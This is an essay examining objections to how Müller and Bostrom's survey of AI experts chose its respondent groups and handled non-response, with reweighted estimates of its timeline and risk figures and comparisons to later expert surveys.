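# Objections to who was polled and who answered in Müller and Bostrom's survey of AI experts

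## What the survey asked, whom it asked and what it found

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford University, polled four groups of people on when machines would match humans at most jobs, how soon after that machines might far surpass humans, and whether the result would be good or bad. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported 170 responses in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median respondent gave machines that match humans at most jobs a 50% chance of existing by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. On average, respondents put the probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at 31%. Bostrom (2014) had already published most of these numbers in *Superintelligence*, his book about machines far more capable than humans in virtually every domain.

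Critics object that Müller and Bostrom invited the wrong groups, that enthusiasts from two conferences dominate the combined figures, and that too few leading researchers replied. One critic, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, ran a rival poll in 2016. MIT Technology Review published a reply to his poll, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

### Why they ran it, and how

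Some people worried that very capable AI would arrive within decades and bring serious risks, while others ignored the idea or treated it as science fiction. Müller and Bostrom wanted to find out how expert opinion divided, and existing polls were little help because most were small or drew on one particular group. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of 123 voters said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, the attempt to build machines with broad rather than narrow abilities) gave several human-level milestones a 50% chance of being reached by dates between 2030 and 2045. Who was polled probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it, because the questions also differed.

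The new poll ran online. Each person got an email with a unique link to a one-page form, and anyone who had not answered got a reminder after ten days and a last one ten days later. The unique links made uninvited answers very unlikely. Müller and Bostrom could not get individual addresses for members of EETN, the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, so they wrote to its mailing list instead and never knew which members had answered.

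The invitation went out under both their names. In the version for highly cited researchers they asked for a few minutes of the recipient's time, "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", and explained that the poll would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody answered. They also told recipients that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its full title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. So a professor who had never heard of either man knew before clicking that one of them was writing a book with "dangers" in the subtitle. The results would also appear on the website of Oxford's Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. (Bostrom lists himself as its director from 2011 to 2014 in *Nick Bostrom—CV*.)

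### The four groups

The PT-AI group consisted of the 88 participants in "Philosophy and Theory of AI", a conference that Müller organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. They received their survey invitations more than a year later. About fifteen of them had come for a workshop on the web and philosophy, and a number of those did not reply. Most of the group worked on theory and did no technical work, and many were wary of large claims for AI. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*, gave a keynote.

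The group that Müller and Bostrom call AGI comes from two meetings in Oxford in December 2012, one on artificial general intelligence, which they hosted, and one on its impacts and risks, which they organised. They announced the poll in person and sent it to the 111 participants about ten days later. Müller and Bostrom describe the participants as committed to the view that AI research should return to general intelligence. The vast majority also do technical work.

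Neither author had a comparable tie to the remaining two groups. EETN has about 250 members, all published AI researchers, and was invited in April 2013. TOP100 consists of the hundred most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search in May 2013. They are senior, older than the average academic and mostly technical, and many of them work in the United States. Müller and Bostrom assumed that most people in EETN and TOP100 would not know them or even have heard of them, and they saw that difference reflected in the response rates.

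A few people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom sent each of them one invitation but counted any response once for every group the person belonged to, so the 170 responses probably came from slightly fewer than 170 people. Of those responses, 107 came from people who named computer science as their home discipline and 20 from philosophers.

### The questions

The questions on the form all depend on the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". Müller and Bostrom coined the term to avoid phrases that people associate with a particular camp, such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence". They also listed "artificial intelligence" as a term to avoid, although it appears in the form's heading and the letter's opening line.

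The survey's definition of HLMI is loose. Rolf Pfeifer, a respondent quoted in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, was not sure what "most human professions" meant, and pointed out that the professions will have changed by the time anything like HLMI exists. Müller and Bostrom concede that they might have done better to specify what "most" meant. Other surveys used more demanding definitions. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked about machines that could replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including scientific creativity and social skills. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues use HLMI to mean machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Because these definitions differ, comparing the surveys' dates directly is a mistake.

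The form began with a list of research approaches, from neural networks to whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), and respondents ticked those that might contribute most to HLMI. Part of the purpose was to get people thinking about what HLMI would take before they named a date. Then came the forecasts:

- By what year is there a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that HLMI exists, if science carries on without major disruption? Respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked "never".
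- Suppose HLMI exists. How likely is it that within 2 years, and within 30 years, machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions? This was the form's working version of superintelligence.
- Suppose HLMI exists. How good or bad is the long-run effect on humanity? Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, running from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

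Tom Ziemke, another respondent, disliked the word "suppose". He wrote that most of the form only makes sense for people who believe HLMI is possible, and wondered how anyone would interpret the answers of non-believers who had to pretend it was. His complaint is fair for the questions about superintelligence and impact, but weaker for those about dates, where a doubter could tick "never".

### The answers

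Here are the response rates and the median years that each group gave for HLMI.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All, pooled | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

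(Wrong versions of this table are in circulation. In AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* the response rate for PT-AI is 43%, which is really the number of replies, and the TOP100 row repeats the pooled dates. The notes of an online reading group, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, have the same wrong dates for TOP100.)

Half the answers are earlier than the median and half are later. The means are much later than the medians. For the pooled 50% question, the mean is 2081 and the median is 2040, because nobody could pick a year before 2012 but a few people picked years in the very distant future.

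Müller and Bostrom also left the "never" answers out of their averages, and presumably out of their medians. That hardly matters at the 10% and 50% marks, where 2 and 7 people ticked "never", but at the 90% mark 28 people did, about one in six. If everyone answered the question and those 28 are counted as later than any year, the median of all 170 answers falls at roughly the 60th percentile of the dated answers. The 2075 figure is therefore probably somewhat too early as a summary of all the respondents' views, though only the raw data could show by how much.

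On the opening question, 17.8% of respondents, or about thirty people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", yet only seven said HLMI would never reach a 50% chance. Perhaps some of the thirty skipped the question about dates or read the option loosely. Müller and Bostrom don't comment on the mismatch.

The pooled median estimate was a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within thirty. The thirty-year medians differed a good deal between groups, at 90% for AGI, 60% for PT-AI, 55% for EETN and 50% for TOP100.

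The paper gives means instead of medians for the long-run impact, so a minority of respondents who gave very high probabilities can raise a figure. These are the mean probabilities for the two bad outcomes.

| Group | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| AGI | 12% | 24% | 36% |
| EETN | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| TOP100 | 13% | 8% | 21% |
| All, pooled | 13% | 18% | 31% |

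The "about one in three" in the paper's abstract comes from the pooled 31%. Müller and Bostrom point out the split between the groups they call theoretical (PT-AI and AGI) and those they call technical (EETN and TOP100). "Theoretical" is a strange word for AGI, since they remark on how many of its participants do technical work. The pooled figure of 18% for "extremely bad" looks about a point too high, because Bostrom gives it as 17.2% in the endnotes to *Superintelligence*, and weighting the four group means by their number of replies gives 17%. The two bad outcomes still total about 31%.

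### Three places where a poll can go wrong

Suppose a town council wants to know whether residents would use a new cycle lane and sends a form to the local cycling club and every household on one street.

Group selection is the choice of whom to invite. If the council invites only a club and a street that are unlike the rest of the town, it will get a wrong answer even if everyone invited fills in the form, so chasing replies does not help.

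Pooling means computing one figure from all the replies together, so each group counts in proportion to its number of replies. If a council surveys a cycling club and some householders, and 70 cyclists and 30 householders answer, the cyclists supply 70% of "the town's view", whatever their share of the population. This effect is easy to undo provided the council also publishes each group's answers separately, as Müller and Bostrom did with their four groups.

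Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ, on the matter in question, from those who don't. In a survey of a street about a cycle lane, for example, the parents of small children might never get round to the form, even though they are the people who would use the lane. Self-selection is non-response bias caused by the survey's subject, as when a resident throws the form away because they think cycle lanes are a silly idea. A low response rate leaves plenty of room for non-response bias but doesn't show that it occurred. If the missing householders were on holiday, the remaining answers may still be representative of the street.

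Showing that the survey has one of these faults doesn't show that it has the others, and they could bias the result in different directions. Inviting too many enthusiasts could make the predicted dates too early, while an unrelated pattern in who didn't respond could make them too late.

### How the authors qualified the results

Müller and Bostrom write that they aimed to "gauge the perception", not to get well-founded predictions, and they ask readers to take the results with some grains of salt. This is a good reply to the complaint that AI researchers are bad at forecasting AI, but not to the complaint that these were the wrong researchers, since a poll of perceptions still depends on whose perceptions it collects. They are less cautious in the next paragraph, where they write that "the experts think" superintelligence will probably arrive within decades and may well turn out badly for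 humanity, and they treat this as reason enough to research its impact. They do address one worry about their sample, that people who find HLMI unlikely or confused would be less inclined to answer, and they pressed a few people who had not replied to check this.

In the book Bostrom is more direct about the sample, which he describes as small and "not necessarily representative of the general expert population". He lists selection biases among the reasons not to read too much into such surveys, but he puts the most stress on the unreliability of the opinions themselves. He concludes only that HLMI has a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, that it might come considerably sooner or much later, and that the topic deserves a closer look.

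He adds that the dates agree with those from other surveys. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because the surveys in his endnote drew on much the same crowd. One is the 2009 poll of AGI conference-goers. Another, apparently, is a 2007 survey by Bruce Klein that Sandberg and Bostrom describe as dominated by AI optimists. The last is Sandberg and Bostrom's own, which got 35 replies at a conference of their institute. They call it an informal poll of "an already self-selected group".

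Bostrom thought the survey's dates put too little probability on late arrival. In his view, the chance that HLMI would still not exist in 2075, or even in 2100, was higher than one in ten. Nils Nilsson, a veteran AI researcher whose estimates Bostrom considered fairly typical of experts in the area, had given 2030, 2050 and 2100 for the same three probabilities, all later than the pooled medians. But Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow HLMI sooner than the respondents did, and he put more weight on extremely good and extremely bad outcomes than on anything in between.

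## Whether the groups polled stand for AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that they wanted to know what probability "the best experts" give to HLMI arriving within a particular time. Only 29 of their 170 replies came from the hundred most cited authors in the field, while well over half came from people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI or on artificial general intelligence. The objection to this sample assumes both that the conference-goers don't think like other AI researchers and that they supplied so many replies that the pooled result mostly reflects their opinions. Both assumptions are needed, because the group would have little effect on the pooled result if it had unusual opinions but supplied only 5% of the replies, or if it was large but had ordinary opinions.

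On his blog Slate Star Codex in 2017, Scott Alexander praised a newer survey for not oversampling "weird futurist conferences". He thought the mix of people polled was more likely than the wording of the question to explain Müller and Bostrom's early dates. He also told his readers that the newer survey's lead author was his girlfriend. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), pointed out that the AGI group was the largest of the four, had the highest response rate and typically gave the earliest predictions. He added that people who work on general intelligence might well be predisposed to think it is near.

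Luke Muehlhauser had the same worry about earlier polls when he wrote *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. According to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he suspected that the polls had sampled optimists too often to be of much use. His later review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), also covered Müller and Bostrom's results. In it he rejected surveys whose participants mostly weren't AI scientists, were mostly HLMI researchers and enthusiasts, or hadn't been picked by any objective criterion. That left only TOP100, so he used its 29 answers and set the other 141 aside.

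### Do the conference-goers think differently?

The AGI group differs from AI researchers in general. Müller and Bostrom call researchers of this kind a small minority. When respondents ticked the approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of the AGI group chose whole brain emulation and nobody in TOP100 did. Müller and Bostrom checked other groups for bias but not this one, because AGI "appears already biased" toward finding HLMI likely.

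Better evidence comes from a later survey that asked both kinds of researcher the same questions. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, approached random attendees at two mainstream AI conferences in 2018, and at a joint conference on human-level AI that included that year's AGI meeting. They got 119 complete answers from the mainstream conferences and 45 from the joint conference. They avoided loaded terms and asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks people are paid to do. They also asked separately about single systems that could do 90% or 99% of those tasks.

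Attendees of the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates than the other respondents in all five scenarios, even after Gruetzemacher and colleagues adjusted for job, region and gender. The gap was clear in the four harder scenarios and borderline in the scenario for 50% of tasks. The regression used the logarithm of the waiting time, and if that was the natural logarithm, the coefficients for the harder scenarios mean that these attendees expected to wait roughly half as long as the others. They were also more confident in their dates.

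As far as dates go, Alexander was wrong to group PT-AI, the philosophy conference, with the AGI conference. PT-AI's members were often sceptical of claims that AI would progress easily, and their median date for a 50% chance of HLMI, 2048, is within two years of EETN's and TOP100's.

### How much of the pool they supply

Here are the four groups' shares of the invitations and of the replies.

| Group | Share of invitations | Share of replies |
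|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 16% | 25% |
| AGI | 20% | 42% |
| EETN | 46% | 15% |
| TOP100 | 18% | 17% |

Together the conference groups received 36% of the invitations and sent 68% of the replies, so the premise that they dominate the pool is true. But the invitation shares aren't necessarily the right weights. EETN received 46% of the invitations because of the length of a mailing list, not because Greece has nearly half the world's AI researchers. Any set of weights for these four groups is somewhat arbitrary, so it makes sense to try several and see how much the answers change.

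### What the mix does to the dates

The pooled 50% date, 2040, is the same as the AGI group's, while the other three groups gave 2048 to 2050. The AGI group alone seems to have determined the pooled date.

The published medians are not enough to work out how much later the date would be with a fairer mix of groups. A group's median is only its middle answer, and the overall median after reweighting the groups also depends on how the other answers are spread. Müller and Bostrom put the raw data online, so anyone can use it to do the calculation.

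The groups' medians still limit how far reweighting the groups could move the overall median. With the "never" answers excluded, as Müller and Bostrom excluded them, no more than half of the answers in each group fall before 2040, and no more than half fall after 2050. The same is true of any weighted mixture of the groups, so its median must lie between 2040 and 2050. By the same reasoning, the median would lie between 2048 and 2050 if the AGI group were dropped.

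So the overweighting makes the 50% date for HLMI at most ten years earlier. That isn't trivial. For someone answering in 2013, correcting it would lengthen the wait from 27 years to 37. Following Muehlhauser and keeping only TOP100, the most cited researchers, also moves the 10% date later, from 2022 to 2024, but moves the 90% date earlier, from 2075 to 2070.

Means are easier to reweight, because multiplying a group's mean by its number of replies gives its total. Weighting the groups by invitations moves the mean 50% date from 2081 to about 2087. The AGI and TOP100 means are almost identical, at 2073 and 2072, but this is weak evidence against the critics because a few very late answers shift the means so much.

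### What the mix does to the risk figure

The impact figures are means, so anyone can reweight them from the paper alone.

| How the groups count | Bad or extremely bad | Extremely bad alone |
|---|---|---|
| By replies, as published | 31% | 18% |
| Equally | 28% | 14% |
| By invitations | 25% | 12% |
| TOP100 only | 21% | 8% |

The survey's headline figure is a one in three chance that superintelligence turns out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers that to one in four. Counting only the most cited researchers lowers it to about one in five and cuts the probability of an existential catastrophe by more than half.

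The risk figure therefore depends more on the mix of groups than the date does. Only the AGI group differed markedly on dates, with PT-AI close to the technical groups. But both conference groups gave much higher risk figures than the technical groups, and together they supplied two thirds of the replies. The subject of the conferences may explain some of this difference in risk figures. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) suggests that a conference on the impacts of AGI attracts people who already think those impacts deserve attention. Only 7 of the 111 people in the AGI group attended just the impacts conference, but Müller and Bostrom don't report how many went to both.

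Leaving out the AGI group would also lower the pooled median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI, from 75% to between 50% and 60%.

One defence is that Müller and Bostrom published each group's answers separately, so nobody has to rely on the pooled results. Alexander himself picked out TOP100's 2050, and Muehlhauser used only that figure. This defends the data well, but the abstract less well. In the abstract, they give the 50% date as "around 2040-2050", which happens to cover all four group medians, but they put the risk at about one in three without mentioning that the technical groups' figure was nearer one in five.

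### Keener, or better informed?

Perhaps the AGI researchers expected HLMI sooner because they knew more about it. Katja Grace, who founded the AI Impacts project, looked at this in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. MIRI had commissioned a collection of public predictions, and from each prediction she took roughly the first year by which the speaker seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. She then compared people who worked on AGI with other AI researchers.

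For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives a median of 2033 for the AGI researchers and 2051 for the others. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty years between the least optimistic. The comparison is rough because Grace sorted the speakers by her own judgement, the predictions span more than a decade, and the groups contain only 13 and 16 statements.

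AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that people who are hopeful by temperament are more likely to make a career of AGI. Because forecasts depend partly on temperament, the group's forecasts will then lean early even if nobody in it reasons badly. People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But Grace allowed that AGI research might really be promising, and that the people closest to it would be the first to notice. The gap between the groups is consistent with all of these explanations. AI Impacts treats its size, roughly two decades, as a probable upper limit on the bias. Mainstream AI researchers also chose their field, so the same argument applies to them, and TOP100 isn't a neutral benchmark either.

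The AGI group may be better informed, but that would answer the objection only if the poll were meant to produce the best forecast. It would not justify giving the group extra weight in a measure of what AI researchers think, and Müller and Bostrom said their aim was to gauge perceptions.

The AGI group's forecasts have held up rather well. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that in 2022 authors at mainstream conferences thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until around 2027, though it could arguably do so by 2023. Between those two years, the conference authors' median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, to 2047 in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. This gives some support to the AGI group, though people who were merely optimistic would also have looked good in a period of fast progress.

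It also weakens a compromise that one comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* proposed against Muehlhauser. The comment argued that the bias is probably a few decades at most and its direction is known, so the surveys can still serve as bounds. For example, if experts give AGI a 10% chance by 2022, the true chance probably isn't higher. This works only if optimism is the main error, because the survey dates aren't safe bounds if researchers can also predict AGI too late.

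### Polls with broader samples

In 2016 Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues surveyed a different group, inviting everyone who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences the year before. Of the 1,634 people invited, 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by about 2061. That is two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's pooled date, though the absence of enthusiasts may not explain all of the difference.

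The comparison isn't a clean test, because the question changed along with the sample. Grace and Salvatier's definition of HLMI is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, since it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A harder target should take longer to reach, as the 2017 paper acknowledges. Wording can also change the answers greatly. When the same team asked some respondents about the automation of all occupations, which is logically much the same thing, the forecast date for a 50% chance was 122 years away instead of 45.

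Alexander's comparison of the risk figures has a similar flaw, because it compares medians from the 2016 survey with means from Müller and Bostrom's. He noticed that the 2016 respondents gave 5% to an extremely bad outcome, close to TOP100's 8% and far from the pooled 18%. Because the measures differ, the resemblance is suggestive at best.

Walsh ran a cleaner test of the dates early in 2017, when he asked 200 authors from two general AI conferences and 101 robotics experts about HLMI, using Müller and Bostrom's definition. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the AI group and 2065 in the robotics group. For a third group, 548 readers of a news website, it was 2039, almost the same as in Müller and Bostrom's pool.

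This supports the critics, but an excess of AGI enthusiasts can't fully explain the gap between the two surveys. Walsh's experts put HLMI more than a decade later than TOP100 and EETN did, so reweighting the groups wouldn't remove it. Either those two groups were also unusual, or something in Walsh's method led to later dates. His respondents had just judged whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations, which may have made them more cautious. They also had to choose from a short list of dates that jumped from 2050 to 2075, and Walsh estimated the median by interpolating between the two.

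Walsh's AI experts and the 2016 respondents gave almost the same date for targets of very different difficulty. Perhaps researchers pay little attention to how the target is defined. If so, the stricter wording explains less of the 2016 result than it seems to.

Where respondents come from may matter more than which conferences are polled. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. This 44-year gap is more than four times the largest difference between Müller and Bostrom's group medians. The dispute over conferences has also continued. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that even the much larger 2023 survey left out the main conferences on AI and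 ethics.

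## Who answered, and whether the silent would have said something else

Muehlhauser dealt with the enthusiasts by using only the TOP100 responses. Only 29 of the 100 people on that list answered, and reweighting their answers cannot recover the views of the other 71. People who think HLMI is very unlikely, or that the idea is confused, had the least reason to answer a survey about it. If many of the 71 felt that way, TOP100's median date of 2050 and its 21% probability of a bad outcome are much better evidence of what researchers who took the subject seriously thought than of what the most cited people in AI thought.

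Müller and Bostrom themselves quote a refusal from Hubert Dreyfus, the keynote speaker at the PT-AI conference, who wrote that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided and showed no understanding of the failure of all work in AI. Dreyfus declined because of his opinion of the subject, which makes this a clear case of self-selection. Müller and Bostrom call his reply characteristic, so others presumably declined for similar reasons.

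But many people ignore surveys for reasons unrelated to their views on the subject. Margaret Mitchell, who wanted AI Impacts to include the ethics conferences in its 2023 survey, was invited to take part and didn't. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. Most of TOP100 were eminent people who had probably never heard of Müller or Bostrom, so some of them probably didn't answer for similar reasons, whatever they thought about HLMI.

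### How far the silence could move the figures

Suppose a share r of a group replies, with a mean answer of R, and the rest would have given a mean of N. The whole group's mean is then rR + (1 − r)N. Subtracting that from R gives the error that comes from using the respondents alone:

**bias = share who did not reply × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)**

A low response rate biases a survey's average only if the people who didn't reply would have answered differently, on average, from those who did, and even a large difference causes little bias if nearly everyone replied.

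The TOP100 respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 21%. If the 71 nonrespondents would have said 10%, the bias is 0.71 × 11, or about 8 points, and the figure for all 100 falls to about 13%. If they were more worried and would have said 35%, it rises to 31%, the same as the pooled result that critics think is too high. This objection applies least to the AGI group, which critics trust least. Because 65% of that group replied, the same 11-point gap would shift its figure by only 4 points.

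The formula works for means and shares but not for medians, so for the dates it is easier to look at the share of the TOP100 group who would put the 50% date at 2050 or earlier. The respondents' median was 2050, so suppose that just over half of them, 15 of the 29, gave a date that early. The share for the whole group is then 15% if none of the 71 who did not answer would have given such a date, and 86% if all of them would have. Without some assumption about those 71, we can learn very little from the survey about when the hundred most cited researchers expected HLMI.

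Neither extreme is believable. It is more useful to ask how much likelier people with early dates were to reply. This table starts from an even split among the respondents and keeps the overall response rate at 29%.

| Early-daters' likelihood of replying, compared with the others' | Early-daters who replied | Others who replied | True share of early-daters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 29% | 29% | 50% |
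| 1.5 times | 36% | 24% | 40% |
| 3 times | 58% | 19% | 25% |

The whole group's median date would fall at about the 58th percentile of the respondents' dates with a factor of 1.5, and at about the 67th with a factor of three.

A factor of three looks too high, because it would mean that 58% of the TOP100 members who expected an early date replied to Müller and Bostrom, who were strangers to them. That is close to the 65% response rate among people who had attended the pair's own conferences ten days before. A factor of 1.5 is more plausible, and it would mean that the published date is somewhat too early but still roughly right.

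### The people they pressed

Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what the non-respondents thought. They picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond, explaining that an answer would help to measure bias. Three answered, one from PT-AI and two from TOP100.

The two from TOP100 expected HLMI much sooner than their group did. Müller and Bostrom report only the differences from the group's figures, which imply that the pair's dates averaged about 2015 for a 10% chance, 2025 for 50% and 2030 for 90%. The one from PT-AI gave dates earlier than the group's mean but later than its median: 55 years later for a 50% chance and 169 years later for 90%. (The 50% date comes out at about 2083 or 2103, depending on the comparison used, so the paper may contain a slip.) Müller and Bostrom say that the sample is too small for a confident judgement,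 but that they found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later.

That describes the three answers fairly, but it isn't very reassuring. If the silent members of TOP100 were evenly split around the group's median, two of them picked at random would both be on the early side one time in four. Even if only 30% of the silent were on the early side, both would be early about one time in eleven. The PT-AI answer could just as well support the critics, since the median is the figure Müller and Bostrom put in their abstract.

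A larger sample of the same kind would still have missed the people who didn't answer, whose opinions matter for the objection. Someone who ignores an invitation and two reminders but answers a personal plea was probably just busy. Dreyfus would not have answered a personal plea, and 25 of the 28 people who received one didn't. Müller and Bostrom also compared only the dates, so the check has no bearing on the risk figure.

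### The doubters who did answer

Some sceptics did fill in the form, but the published figures exclude the 28 people who ticked "never" at the 90% mark. If they are included, and assuming everyone answered the question, only about 42% of respondents chose 2075 or earlier. So "half the experts expect a 90% chance by 2075" is wrong even as a statement about the people who replied. At the 50% mark, only seven people ticked "never", and including them lowers the share who said 2040 or earlier from half to about 48%.

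This was avoidable. A median needs only the order of the answers, so researchers can rank "never" after every date. Grace and colleagues did roughly this in 2023. They entered "never" as 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference to their results.

The 28 also show that some doubters replied, though most of them were mild doubters. Someone who thinks HLMI will never be 90% likely may still think it will probably arrive, and at least 21 of the 28 did not tick "never" at 50%. We can't tell from their replies how many people like Dreyfus didn't respond.

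### What a low response rate proves

Many readers reject a survey as soon as they see that most people didn't answer it. A commenter called lilly took roughly this view of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post on the forum of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and takes AI risk seriously), lilly wrote that a response rate below about 70% raises concerns about non-response bias, and that the standard is more than 60% at the medical journal JAMA and more than 65% at the BMJ.

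Only the AGI group, of the four that Müller and Bostrom surveyed, meets JAMA's rule on response rates. It would be odd to conclude that a conference of AGI enthusiasts gives the best picture of AI researchers, so critics can't use the rule to judge how well a group represents them.

In 2008, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva tested the link between response rates and bias. They collected 959 estimates from 59 surveys in which the true values were known, so they could measure the bias directly. According to *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017), they found very little correlation between a survey's response rate and the bias in its estimates. Brick and Tourangeau later reanalyzed the same data, giving each survey a single bias score instead of treating the estimates separately. Their results depended somewhat on how they built the score, so the question isn't completely settled.

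The weak correlation makes sense because the response rate is only one of the formula's two factors, and the other can differ from question to question within one survey. The silent members of TOP100 might have agreed with the rest about neural networks and disagreed about existential catastrophe. So a critic who points to the 29% response rate also needs some reason to think that those who didn't answer had different opinions. Dreyfus's letter is only one letter, but it is such a reason.

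### The same charge against a bigger survey

AI Impacts has had to answer this objection at much greater length. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. That is about half of TOP100's rate, but Grace and colleagues did far more to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they replied.

They described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. They also offered each person $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after a pilot in which the paid group replied at a substantially higher rate than the unpaid one. Payment gives people a reason to answer even if they find the subject dull or silly. Recipients could still have guessed more about the subject, because the emails carried some of the team's names and links to earlier surveys. Müller and Bostrom, by contrast, had told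 TOP100 that the answers would go into a book with "Dangers" in its title.

An audience that knows the subject in advance can answer very differently from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll at Harvard that used a slightly altered version of one of AI Impacts' questions about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Before the event, the audience's median answer was about 50%, while the AI researchers' median in 2023 was 5%. Self-selection explains only part of that gap, since the audience was a different population and answered more than two years later.

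Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list.

That last number supports Mitchell's guess that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email and are more eager to be heard. But any such skew seems to matter little for the risk figure. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations and 48% of those with twenty years or more in their field. TOP100's members were both highly cited and old, so this is mild evidence that the 71 were a little less worried than a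 typical researcher. It doesn't show that they were less worried than the 29, who were also old and highly cited.

These comparisons can only detect differences that appear in public records, but lilly's complaint was about opinions. Lilly thought that many AI researchers aren't concerned about risk and so may never have opened the survey. Grace replied that the invitation hadn't been that specific, and asked where lilly's picture of researchers' opinions came from and why it was less biased than a survey. Lilly had based it on conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the results didn't match the views of friends and colleagues. I think most readers would agree that Grace has the stronger argument, because two professors' acquaintances are a much smaller and less random sample than the survey's 2,778 paid respondents.

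Another commenter asked how large the bias would have to be. About 40% of respondents put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. If worried researchers were three times as likely as others to reply, the true share would be about 20%. The commenter found a factor of three implausible for a survey about "progress in AI" and suggested 1.5, about the size of the largest differences between demographic groups. That would put the true share between 30% and 50%, depending on the direction of the bias.

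The headline median of 5% is sensitive to who responded. Of the respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If researchers with that view were about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, only half of all the researchers polled would hold it, and any larger difference would put the median below 5%. Even if they were three times as likely to respond, nearly a third of the researchers would still put the probability at 5% or above.

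### People who saw the questions and left

The closest parallel to Dreyfus in the 2023 survey is Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to answer. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe, and that some required respondents to assume HLMI would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. A vague invitation can't prevent this kind of refusal, because the person has already opened the form.

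Non-response could have had only a limited effect. Besides the 2,778 respondents, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Even in the most extreme case, where all of them would have put an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share at 5% or above would fall from 58% to about 49%, just enough to move the median below 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that these people could see only the first three pages without answering, and that extinction came up only on the third. Of those who started answering, 95% reached the end.

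Grace's best evidence in the *FAQ* is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar. So an excess of committed worriers can't have produced the headline figure. But this doesn't cover people like Dietterich, who had thought about the subject and stayed out because he disliked the questions. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve of the tens of thousands used it, and two of them mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent. One didn't want such research to encourage calls for slowing AI progress, and the other didn't want long-term risks to take attention from systemic problems. Like Dietterich, both stayed out at least partly because of their opinions.

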